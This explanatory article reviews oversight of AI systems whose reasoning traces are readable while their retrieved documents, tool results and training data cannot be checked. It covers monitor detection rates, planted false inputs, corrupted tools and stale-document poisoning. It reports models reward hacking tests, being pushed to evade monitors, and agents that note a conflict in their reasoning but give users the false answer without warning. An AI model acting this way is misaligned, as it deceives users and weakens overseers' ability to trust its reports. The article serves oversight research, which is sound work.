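# Oversight when an AI's reasoning is readable but its input data is not

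## Reasoning traces, input data and what an overseer can check

Oversight of an AI system means checking its work to decide whether to rely on it. Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second AI model can read that text. But the reasoning depends on documents, database records, search results and facts learned in training. An overseer who can follow every step may have no practical way to check this material, and if it is wrong, sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer that appears carefully worked out.

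These systems are built around a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in text before it answers or acts. That text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only its context: the user's question, the developer's instructions, any documents supplied and the trace so far. The context has a limited size, so a system with a large document store needs retrieval, a search step that copies selected material into the context. In a tool call, the model writes a request, such as a database query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the context. A model that makes many such calls in sequence with little human direction is an agent.

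Input data is everything a conclusion relies on besides the reasoning: retrieved documents, tool results, stored memory, records from the user, and training data. The overseer is the person, organisation or monitor that must decide whether to rely on the conclusion. A monitor is a model that reads another model's trace or answer and flags problems. Legibility is how well a person or a monitor can follow the trace. Auditability is how well an overseer can establish where the input data came from, whether anyone altered it, and what is missing from it.

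### Why developers value readable traces

Much of a language model's computation happens in numbers that nobody can yet interpret well, so a trace in ordinary language is a rare opportunity for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in the trace. First, nearly all leading models are transformers, in which computation passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. An intermediate result can get from a high layer back to a low one only as text the model has written, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the trace. Second, models tend to think out loud even when they could manage without it. Some have written "Let's hack" in the trace before exploiting a flaw in a test.

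OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. One of them sets the model a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the researchers can check whether a monitor found signs of it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores monitors by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only the reasoning trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and monitors with access to everything generally did best.

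"Everything" here means everything in the agent's run, including tool results. No monitor can read a document that the search never returned.

The same developers call this readability fragile. Korbak and colleagues list several threats: training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift from normal English, training that rewards nice-looking traces may teach models to hide things, and new designs may reason in internal numerical states instead of text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took up the argument in its *Issue Brief* (2026), which treats trace monitoring as one layer of defence among several. The Forum asks developers, other things being equal, to avoid training traces to "look nice" and to prefer designs that need written reasoning.

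Some monitorability has already been lost. In December 2025 OpenAI found that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at the scale it then used did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, based largely on tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitors. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, gives three causes: reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) records similar concerns from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind still describes the traces of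 its Gemini 4 Argon as legible.

Davies and Bearman also set out five conditions for trace monitoring to work. The trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, use readable language, reflect the real computation, enable a monitor to catch harm, and provide information that the system's actions alone don't. These conditions concern the model, the trace or the monitor, not the input data, so a system could meet all five while reasoning from a forged document.

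### An invented drug review

Suppose a safety officer asks an AI system whether a drug is safe. The system has a store of 2,000 reports from hospitals, clinical trials and patients. It retrieves 40 of them, cites 10 and concludes that the drug is safe. The officer can read the whole reasoning trace, which is clear and orderly, but cannot read the reports in bulk. The 1,960 reports that never reached the model are called the excluded pool.

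Suppose one report in the store describes a patient whose liver failed three weeks after they started the drug. That fact has to be preserved through eight steps between the hospital bed and the conclusion.

| Step | What happens to the liver-failure report | What the officer normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A doctor examines the patient and writes an account | Nothing of the event itself |
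| Collection | The hospital sends the account to the store, where a clerk adds a severity code | A general description of the store |
| Indexing | Software cuts the report into passages and turns each into a list of numbers for searching | Almost nothing |
| Query | The model writes search terms, perhaps "common side effects" | The terms, if the trace or a log contains them |
| Ranking and cutoff | The search software scores all the reports and keeps the best 40 | The 40 results, but rarely the scores or the report in 41st place |
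| Formatting | Software strips out the layout, trims the text and pastes it into the prompt | Titles or links, seldom the exact text |
| Context | The model has the pasted text available as it reasons | The same text, if the operator kept a copy |
| Conclusion | The model weighs the reports and writes its answer | The trace, the answer and 10 citations |

The officer has a good view of what is at the bottom of the table but a poor view of what is at the top. Most of the selection happens in the middle, much of it before the model writes anything. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that indexing determines, before any query exists, where evidence can sit. If the software splits a report between the drug's name and the word "liver", a search for both may miss it. Rewriting the user's question into search terms has a similar weakness,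 because a bad rewrite still returns an answer, only a weaker one, "with no trace of where it was lost". In older systems, the designer sets the order of these steps. In an agent, the model decides whether to search again, so more of the searching appears in its run, but the index is just as hidden.

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured where answers were lost in a small test system with 500 questions and 20,958 paragraphs. The software cut paragraphs into passages of fixed length and discarded very short leftovers. Before any search began, 23 of the 500 answers were already missing with the shortest passages and 3 with the longest. Averaged over all passage lengths, a search that kept five passages found the right paragraph for 83% of questions and put the answer into the context for 80%. The model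 then gave exactly the right answer for 37%. Much of that final drop came from using a small, old model with a tiny context, so it is weak evidence about current models. The earlier losses happened in the search software, and a better model reading the same context could not have recovered those answers.

Data that reaches the context may not influence the AI's judgement either. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse company filings, found that a disclosure the system could retrieve on demand lost its effect on the system's judgement as the context grew. So the liver-failure report might rank 12th and appear in full in the context, but still make no difference.

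Citations are a poor guide to what a system read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers that commercial search assistants gave in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. In the drug review, the model doesn't cite 30 of the 40 reports it retrieved, and the officer may not know whether it judged them irrelevant, left them out because they conflicted with its conclusion, or overlooked them.

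### Four separate questions

Whether the officer can read the reasoning is the easiest thing to establish. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow). The score deliberately excludes correctness, so a confused argument in plain English can score 4. The paper separately scores "coverage", which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A trace built on 40 hand-picked reports could therefore get the top coverage score if no steps were missing.

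Faithfulness is harder to check, because it concerns whether the trace matches the process that produced the answer. A model may settle on "safe" at once and write the justification afterwards. Google DeepMind's alignment team argues in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that unfaithful traces mostly occur on easy tasks, where the model does not need the text, and that traces on hard tasks should be informative. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks the model could not do without its trace, which is some evidence against relying too heavily on this argument. Even a perfectly faithful trace would show the officer only which reports the model relied on, and those reports could still be wrong.

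An overseer with the trace and all the relevant data can still misjudge whether the conclusion follows. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a jury of three AI models. The jurors had a piece of computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. One analysis claimed that hidden null characters would make the program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted it unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the supposed mismatch cannot arise. Across the three models under review, the jury marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that humans had judged incorrect. The result covers one kind of task and one set of jurors, but missing data cannot explain it.

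The last question is whether the premises are true and complete. In the drug review, this overlaps with the question of whether the conclusion follows from them. Suppose all 10 cited reports are accurate and none mentions serious harm. To conclude that the drug is safe, the model needs a further premise, that the other 1,990 reports contain nothing worse. The trace may never state that premise, and nothing in the trace could establish it. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, makes the general point that accurate citations can still be an unrepresentative sample of the evidence.

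### Readable or unreadable, auditable or not

Legibility and auditability vary independently, and real systems occupy all four combinations. Two models that OpenAI released for labelling online content are legible and auditable, the most favourable combination. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, they apply a policy that the user supplies and provide their full chain of thought. The overseer can see both the policy and the post. Customers of other products see less of the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, found that OpenAI gives customers of its reasoning models summaries instead of raw traces, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default.

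| | Auditable data | Unauditable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable reasoning** | A gpt-oss-safeguard model labels one post under a two-page written policy | The invented drug review: a full trace, and 2,000 reports that nobody can read in bulk |
| **Unreadable reasoning** | An OpenAI reasoning model checks one short contract; the customer gets a summary of the reasoning but can read the contract | OpenAI's GPT-4o search models in spring 2025: no reasoning trace, and a search log that seems to leave out pages the system read |

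A system's place in the table depends on who the overseer is. OpenAI's staff can read traces that its customers cannot, and a hospital can open patient files that a regulator's contractor cannot. Training data is a partial exception to the left-hand column, because every model draws on background knowledge that the overseer cannot inspect. This matters less when the input is a short policy and a single post than it would in a drug review.

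### Why data goes unread

The most obvious obstacle to checking the input data is its volume. At ten minutes a report, the officer would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read the whole store and check an answer that the system may have produced in minutes. Confidentiality can also prevent an overseer from reading the data at all, since permission to see a model's trace does not include permission to see patients' records. Some data is not in a form that people can read. Muthyam's search index stored each passage as a list of 384 numbers, and no one could tell by looking at the list whether it matched the text.

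Web pages change, so an overseer who follows a link a week later may not see what the model saw. Sometimes there is also no record that the model retrieved the page. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its search log. They suspect that OpenAI trims the log, though the model may also have cited some pages from memory.

Knowledge absorbed in training is the hardest to audit because it reaches the answer without a search. In the same data, 15.6% of answers involved no recorded page visit even though the assistants were in search mode. Tracing such an answer to its source would require at least a list of what the model trained on, and developers tend to keep those lists private. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* says that Google, when asked about its main sources of new human-generated training data, declined to disclose them "for safety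 and security reasons".

### False, altered and omitted data

The officer has to watch for three problems with the data, and a check that catches one can miss the others. A report is false if it was wrong from the start, for example because a doctor blamed liver failure on alcohol when the drug caused it. Finding that error takes independent evidence, such as the patient's blood tests or a second doctor's opinion. A report is altered if it was right at the source and changed on the way, for example because a clerk coded a "serious" event as "minor" or an intruder edited the file. Comparing the report with an earlier copy is enough to find the change, but it won't catch a false report, because the copies match. A report can also be accurate but out of date or mislabelled, and so mislead a model that takes it for a recent one or for a report on a different drug.

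Omitted data is true and unaltered, but the model never reads it. If the remaining items are each true but misleading as a set, the result is cherry-picking, whether or not anyone intended it. A badly worded query can cause this as thoroughly as a dishonest analyst can. Checking the material the model did read will not reveal the omission. The officer could open all 40 retrieved reports, confirm with each hospital that they are genuine and correct, and still not find the report of liver failure that ranked 41st.

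## What the reasoning trace shows when an input is false

If a clerk has miscoded the liver-failure report as "minor", the officer can still read every step the model takes from the wrong code to its conclusion. To test whether a trace reveals such an error, researchers plant false inputs, so they know which input is false and what the right answer is. Three experiments from September 2026 did this with medical questions, agents' tools and data tables.

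### A false sentence in a medical question

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, took 8,627 multiple-choice questions from a clinician-reviewed benchmark and added one false sentence to the end of each. In one version, the sentence was fabricated evidence for a particular wrong option, such as a claim about which duct drains part of the liver. In the other, the sentence asserted, without evidence, that the same option was correct, as in "The correct answer is D." Control runs added either nothing or a true sentence.

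Three models answered the questions. R1-14B, a small open model from DeepSeek, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, provide their full reasoning traces. GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI, provides only its answer, which usually includes a short explanation.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option with no added sentence | 12% | 8% | 5% |
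| Chose it after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Answers that did not mention the fabricated evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Answers that did not mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Of answers silent about the evidence, share that chose the wrong option | 9% | 15% | 2% |
| Of answers silent about the assertion, share that chose the wrong option | 88% | 72% | 61% |

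The bare assertion gave the models no medical reason to change their answers, yet it misled all three more often than the fabricated evidence did. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% with the evidence and to 44% with the assertion. True sentences were even more effective, bringing every model to the correct option more than 88% of the time. The stated source also mattered. An assertion credited to an authority such as a clinical guideline moved GPT-5.4 towards the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 53 for one with no stated source and only 4 for one credited to the patient. Mislabelling a statement's source can therefore do as much harm as the statement itself.

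The researchers looked at 1,153 questions where the false sentence had no stated source. A judge model marked whether each trace and each answer mentioned the sentence, and a human reviewer agreed with 97 of 100 of these judgements. The two open models left the sentence out of only 2% to 19% of their traces, but they left it out of their answers much more often. For example, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in at least 94% of its traces but left it out of 93% of its answers. An overseer who saw only the answer would usually have missed an influence that was plain in the trace.

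The judge counted fabricated evidence as mentioned even when the model restated it as its own medical knowledge. An overseer who read such a trace would see the false claim presented as fact, without a warning that it was false.

A false sentence can also influence the reasoning in a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this with transplant resampling, on 40 traces in which R1-14B reached the wrong answer without mentioning the sentence that had prompted it. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence, pasted the part before the cut under a copy of the question without the false sentence, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the pasted reasoning.

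The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace with fabricated evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through with a bare assertion. This suggests that false evidence shapes the reasoning from early on, while an assertion acts mainly near the conclusion. But the test covered only 20 traces of each kind from one small model. It also didn't compare them with ordinary traces, in which the model may commit to an answer late anyway.

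In the last part of the study, the researchers tested whether a monitor, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini, could catch the corrupted decisions. The monitor read a clean copy of the question and either the trace or the answer, then scored how likely it was that something outside the medical evidence had influenced the decision. The researchers set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of clean runs. With general instructions, the monitor caught 46% of corrupted decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces and at most 18% from any model's answers. When given a description of the warning signs, it caught 78% from the best traces and 32% from the best answers. Access to a trace didn't guarantee good detection, since even with that description the monitor caught only 41% from R1-14B's traces.

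The 78% figure is probably too optimistic for an overseer in the field. The researchers wrote the description of warning signs after studying the same runs they then tested it on. The monitor also had a clean copy of the case, so it could detect claims that were not in it. The safety officer has no clean copy of the liver-failure report and would have to go back to the hospital for the original, which would already be an audit of the data.

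Fabricated evidence is closer to a false document than a bare assertion is, and without the extra guidance the monitor was worse at detecting its effects. From gpt-oss-120b's traces, it caught 28% of the decisions corrupted by fabricated evidence, compared with 58% of those corrupted by the bare assertion. False alarms would also be a practical problem. If 10 of every 1,000 decisions were corrupt, even the best monitor would catch about 8 of them and flag about 50 sound ones.

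The monitor was also detecting influence, which is different from error. When no sentence had been added, its scores barely separated wrong answers from right ones. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that influence is harder to detect when it comes from a passing remark. In two of four kinds of task, monitors' detection rates were 41 to 46 points lower than when the user openly told the model to act on the same detail and hide it.

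### False results from tools

A model that answers a single question has to work with the text it gets. An agent can search again, rerun a calculation or consult another source, so it has more chances to discover a false input. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often agents take those chances. They gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned:

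- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. A model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, for example by naming a former German chancellor as the current one.
- **Sub-agent.** The agents asked a second model, called a sub-agent, for summaries of papers and novels. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one.
- **Code executor.** The agents ran programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The software multiplied or divided each printed number by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

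The adoption rate is how often the agent repeated the false content in its final answer, as a share of the cases in which it received that content. The override rate is the same measure, limited to questions that the model answers correctly without any tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
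| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Tools are meant to supply information the model lacks, so a high adoption rate is not in itself evidence of bad reasoning. The override rate is more worrying, since in those cases the model could have given the right answer on its own. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results. When the search results gave an answer to a completely different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents still repeated it 12.6% of the time.

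Stronger models did better, but in a smaller test with 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases, with override rates of 33% to 40%. The small sample leaves wide margins of error, and the test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Another of the team's tests is more like the drug review. A sub-agent read a long document and wrote a report, and the agent answered a multiple-choice question without seeing the document. When the researchers replaced one decisive sentence in the report, seven models gave the false answer 94.7% of the time on average. Without the report, the models got only 40% of the questions right, so they had little basis for rejecting it.

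Whether a model accepts a false value also seems to depend on where the value comes from. Six models adopted the false arithmetic results 40.2% of the time when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers in the prompt. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to use, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

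### Conflicts that appear in the trace but not in the answer

The traces from these runs are the best evidence that reading a trace can help with false data. Two of the models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, provide full traces. The smaller one repeated a false result from the code executor as its final answer in 355 runs. In 312 of them, its final stretch of reasoning mentioned a conflict or some other problem with the result, and in 259 it contained the correct value. None of the 355 final answers included a warning to the user. The larger model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of 173 such runs and contained the correct value in 111, but its final answer included a warning in only 12.

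An overseer who read those traces would have had good reason to stop and check. The traces were less helpful for web search, where a model can't check a result by redoing the calculation. In the search runs where the two models adopted the false answer, they mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of those runs and stated the correct value in 18% and 29%. These rates may be somewhat high, because the judge model that read the traces also counted rounding or formatting problems as conflicts, and human reviewers rejected about one in six of the conflicts it reported in a sample of search traces.

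Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, mini and nano, provide only summaries of their reasoning, and those summaries mentioned a conflict in 4% to 15% of cases. An overseer who sees only the summaries cannot tell whether the models noticed fewer conflicts or the summaries left them out.

Final answers were a poor substitute for the trace in every family. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of answers that repeated false content from search or the code executor warned the user about it. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

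Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on three models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, just after the code executor returned its first result. Among runs in which the model accepted the result, the classifiers could separate correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly. A model's activations can therefore contain information about an error that its answer doesn't reflect. But the models could mostly do this arithmetic unaided, and many of the false results had the wrong sign, so the finding doesn't show that a classifier could recognise a false hospital report.

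### Asking the model to check

If models often notice a conflict and then ignore it, telling them to act on it might help. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. The first was to compare each result with what the model already knew. The second was to verify any conflicting result another way, such as with a new search or a different calculation method. The third was to report conflicts to the user. In a separate test, they attached a reliability label to each false search result and told the model to consider the label.

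| Adoption rate for false results | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicts by another route | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Results labelled "low" reliability | 70.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Results labelled "high" reliability | 74.9% | not tested | not tested |

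The instruction to compare had the largest effect on search and the sub-agent, but it made the models 3 to 4 points less accurate when the tools returned correct results. Almost all of the loss in search came from one Qwen model. The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy in this way, which makes it the better default. Its benefit was uneven, however. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false arithmetic from 60% to 31% but had no effect on the same model's adoption of false search results.

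The labels had a modest effect when the models were instructed to consider them, and no reliable effect otherwise. Even when a false result carried an accurate warning that it was unreliable, the models repeated it about seven times in ten. Further training did not solve the problem either. The most consistent method the team tried lowered adoption of false results by 1 to 5 points.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that analyse data. Their software changed what a tool returned but left the underlying table intact. In one example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue and gets the right amount attached to the wrong store. They ran GPT-5.4 mini in three agent frameworks on 118 tasks, and the false results cut its success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. In 27% to 53% of the runs that received a false result, the agent ended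 by repeating it without having checked anything or remarked on a problem.

The two studies seem to disagree about the value of checking. In Tao and Yin's main comparison, a second attempt with no instruction to verify anything raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%. A second attempt with explicit instructions to verify the first answer reached 90%, and one with a longer checklist reached 97%. Human graders scored the plain retry and the verification instruction equally on 20 tasks, so the instruction may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped more than a plain retry.

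Differences in what the second check returned explain most of the disagreement. In that comparison, the software corrupted only one result, so an agent that looked at the table again would see the correct data. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the code executor altered every number by the same factor each time, and the sub-agent gave the same false summary however often the agent asked. When Tao and Yin corrupted later results as well, they found 101 runs out of 1,572 in which the agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned corrupted data. In a more controlled test they then ran on public datasets, agents that started again with clean evidence succeeded all 48 times, and agents whose evidence was still fully corrupted never succeeded.

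*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), a smaller study of mathematical agents, fits this pattern. It corrupted one tool result per problem across 31 problems. Two Claude models got 72% and 81% right with no check, and 100% when the software made them reconsider every answer. When checking was optional, accuracy was between 79% and 85%, largely because the agents seldom used the checking tools. Here too a repeated call returned the true value, and the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool.

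A line such as "I have verified this figure" in a reasoning trace is useful as evidence only if the overseer knows where the model got the figure it checked against. If the model ran the same query on the same altered file, the two figures will match and the trace will look more careful.

### Influence, conflict and truth

These experiments support two uses of a trace, each of which gives the overseer something specific to check. A trace can indicate that an item influenced the answer, as when a model quotes a report and builds its argument on it. This is good evidence of influence but not proof, and removing the item to see whether the answer changes is a stronger test. A trace can also show that the model detected a conflict, as in the Qwen runs where the correct value appeared in the reasoning and the false one in the answer.

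An item may be false even if the model does not question it in the trace. If a false report is consistent with the rest of the context and with the model's background knowledge, the model will reason from it just as it would from a true one, and nothing in the trace will distinguish the two cases.

The less independent information a model has, the more often this will happen. In the search experiment, Yang and colleagues found an adoption rate of 60% for facts that never change and 77% for facts that change quickly. For summaries of scientific papers, the rate was 24% for papers published before the models' training data ended and 55% for later ones. A record of one patient's reaction to a drug is an extreme case, because no model could have learned from its training what happened to that patient. If the severity code says "minor" and nothing else in the file contradicts it, an instruction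 to verify conflicting results would not be triggered.

The absence of any mention is harder still to interpret, because its meaning depends on the kind of false input. A model that uses fabricated evidence in its reasoning will normally mention it, so if the answer doesn't, the model has probably disregarded the evidence. Of roughly 600 GPT-5.4 answers that didn't mention the fabricated evidence, only about 12 were wrong. A bare assertion, however, gives the model nothing to reason with, so the model can choose the suggested option and defend it with real facts from the case without mentioning the suggestion. Of roughly 1,000 GPT-5.4 answers that didn't mention the assertion, about 610 were wrong.

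The judge counted repeating a false claim as a mention, but not merely arriving at the suggested option, which explains part of this contrast. The figures also describe answers rather than traces. Traces that didn't mention the sentence were much rarer than answers that didn't, but the resampling test shows that either kind of sentence can still influence such traces.

An overseer rarely knows in advance whether any input is false, or what kind of false input to expect. If the drug review's trace never mentions liver failure, the officer can't tell from it whether the model passed over the report because of the wrong severity code or the search never returned the report.

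## How data is corrupted or misdescribed before the model reads it

Some failures happen before the model starts to reason, such as a wrong severity code or a search that misses a relevant report. Many of these are accidents. A doctor copies an old note, an outdated guideline stays in the document store, or software shortens a list without indicating that it did. Other failures are deliberate, as when an attacker plants a false document.

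### Errors copied forward in records

Doctors often write a patient's daily note by copying an earlier one and editing it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed about 104 million clinical notes and found that half of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

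Copied text goes out of date quickly when a patient's condition is changing. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, compared the copied text in 173 intensive-care notes with test results, medication records and scan reports. They found errors in 86% of the notes, with an average of three per note. One note stated that staff were stopping a heart drug because a blood-oxygen reading had improved, but the reading had since fallen and staff had restarted the drug. Another, copied from two days earlier, stated "No new imaging" although the patient had undergone two scans in the past day.

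Copying may not have caused all of these errors. Most were omissions, such as a current antibiotic missing from the treatment plan, which a doctor typing from scratch might also have made. Only out-of-date statements, 11% of the errors, became more common as the share of copied text rose. The study relied on one reviewer and covered one hospital unit. *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of clinicians' views, also describes the risk of pasting text into the wrong patient's chart.

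Copying can also make an error look well supported. Suppose one doctor wrongly blames a patient's liver failure on alcohol and four colleagues copy the sentence. A model that reads all five notes may treat them as five independent opinions, and its reasoning trace will cite five genuine documents.

AI systems now write some of these notes as well as reading them. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when an AI-written passage mentions a possible diagnosis that the rest of the record does not support. They inserted such diagnoses into the records of 300 hospital admissions from before these tools existed, then had other models summarise each stay. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 25% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16% when it does not. Five other models repeated it in 3% to 31%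 of summaries. The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than a fact, but the summaries' scores on standard quality measures did not detectably change.

A clinician who reviewed 24 of these cases judged that only 14 of the inserted diagnoses were unsupported, so the test was less reliable than its design suggests. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

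### Documents that are no longer valid

An outdated document can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They gave models an outdated document on questions that the models could answer correctly without it. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even when the models were not told to trust it. Search software that favoured newer documents reduced the problem by 5 to 10 percentage points, provided the documents' recorded dates were accurate.

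When a document is withdrawn, copies of it often carry no notice of the withdrawal. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one large collection of scientific papers contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Without a notice, models don't reliably identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models read the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, and each described at least 82% of them as not retracted. The models often explained that the text gave no sign of a retraction, but an abstract written before a retraction would not mention it.

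An operator might therefore give a judge model a register of which documents have been replaced, and have it check each answer's citations. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when that register has gaps. They used a series of internet technical standards whose publisher records every replacement. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old standard after the new one took effect. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but the researchers removed sentences stating that one replaced the other, so the judge had to infer the replacement.

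When the judges also had a correct register entry, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, as a simple software lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| What the judge had besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
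|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Register entry: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Register entry: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", labelled an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", plus a warning that the register has gaps | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete register than with no register, and they passed most of the bad citations without comment. The result was similar when the entry read "no replacement recorded", which was true. An omission can therefore mislead a judge that can see the evidence, even if the register contains no false statement.

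Warning the judges about the gaps restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that a later document had amended but not replaced, compared with none when the register appeared authoritative. It had raised the same number of false alarms with no register, so the warning probably led it to ignore the register rather than weigh it against the texts.

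Judging by the figures, it would probably work better to have ordinary software check the register and the judge read only the texts, though Shah and colleagues did not test this. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this arrangement would have caught 47 of the 48 errors, compared with 25 when the model read the incomplete register itself. It would also have raised six false alarms on the 48 amended standards. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because most of these replacements had almost the same title as the original. Where the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 errors from the texts alone.

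### Tools that misdescribe their own results

A document can be true and current and still mislead the model because of how software presents it. The Pilsudski Institute in New York uses an AI research assistant to search a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When an agent searched for documents from 1920, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 from that year. The tool never fetched more than 20 at a time, and its output did not mention the limit.

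Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, traces such errors to formatters, the pieces of code that turn a tool's internal result into the text a model reads. The search itself worked as designed. An audit of the archive's system found four kinds of defect:

- Scope: a search within a single document read only the first million characters of each text but printed "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents were longer than that, and in seven of them at least one word appeared only in the unread part, so a search for it wrongly found nothing.
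- Completeness: the tool reported the number of results it had fetched and left out the total. For 90 different years, the archive held more documents than one search could return.
- Uncertainty: the tool estimated a page number from how far through the text a word appeared, then printed the estimate as if it were exact. Reviewers caught this defect before release, and Jeffries recreated it for the experiment.
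- Identifiers: documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, but both used plain whole numbers. Nearly every document number was also the number of some unrelated scan, so an agent that mixed them up got the wrong page and no error message. This had already happened in live use.

Jeffries measured the effects with 40 test cases, ten for each defect, and wrote every tool result in two versions. One used the misleading wording, and the other described the same result clearly, for example "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. The main results cover 32 of the cases, because Jeffries used the other eight to refine the grading.

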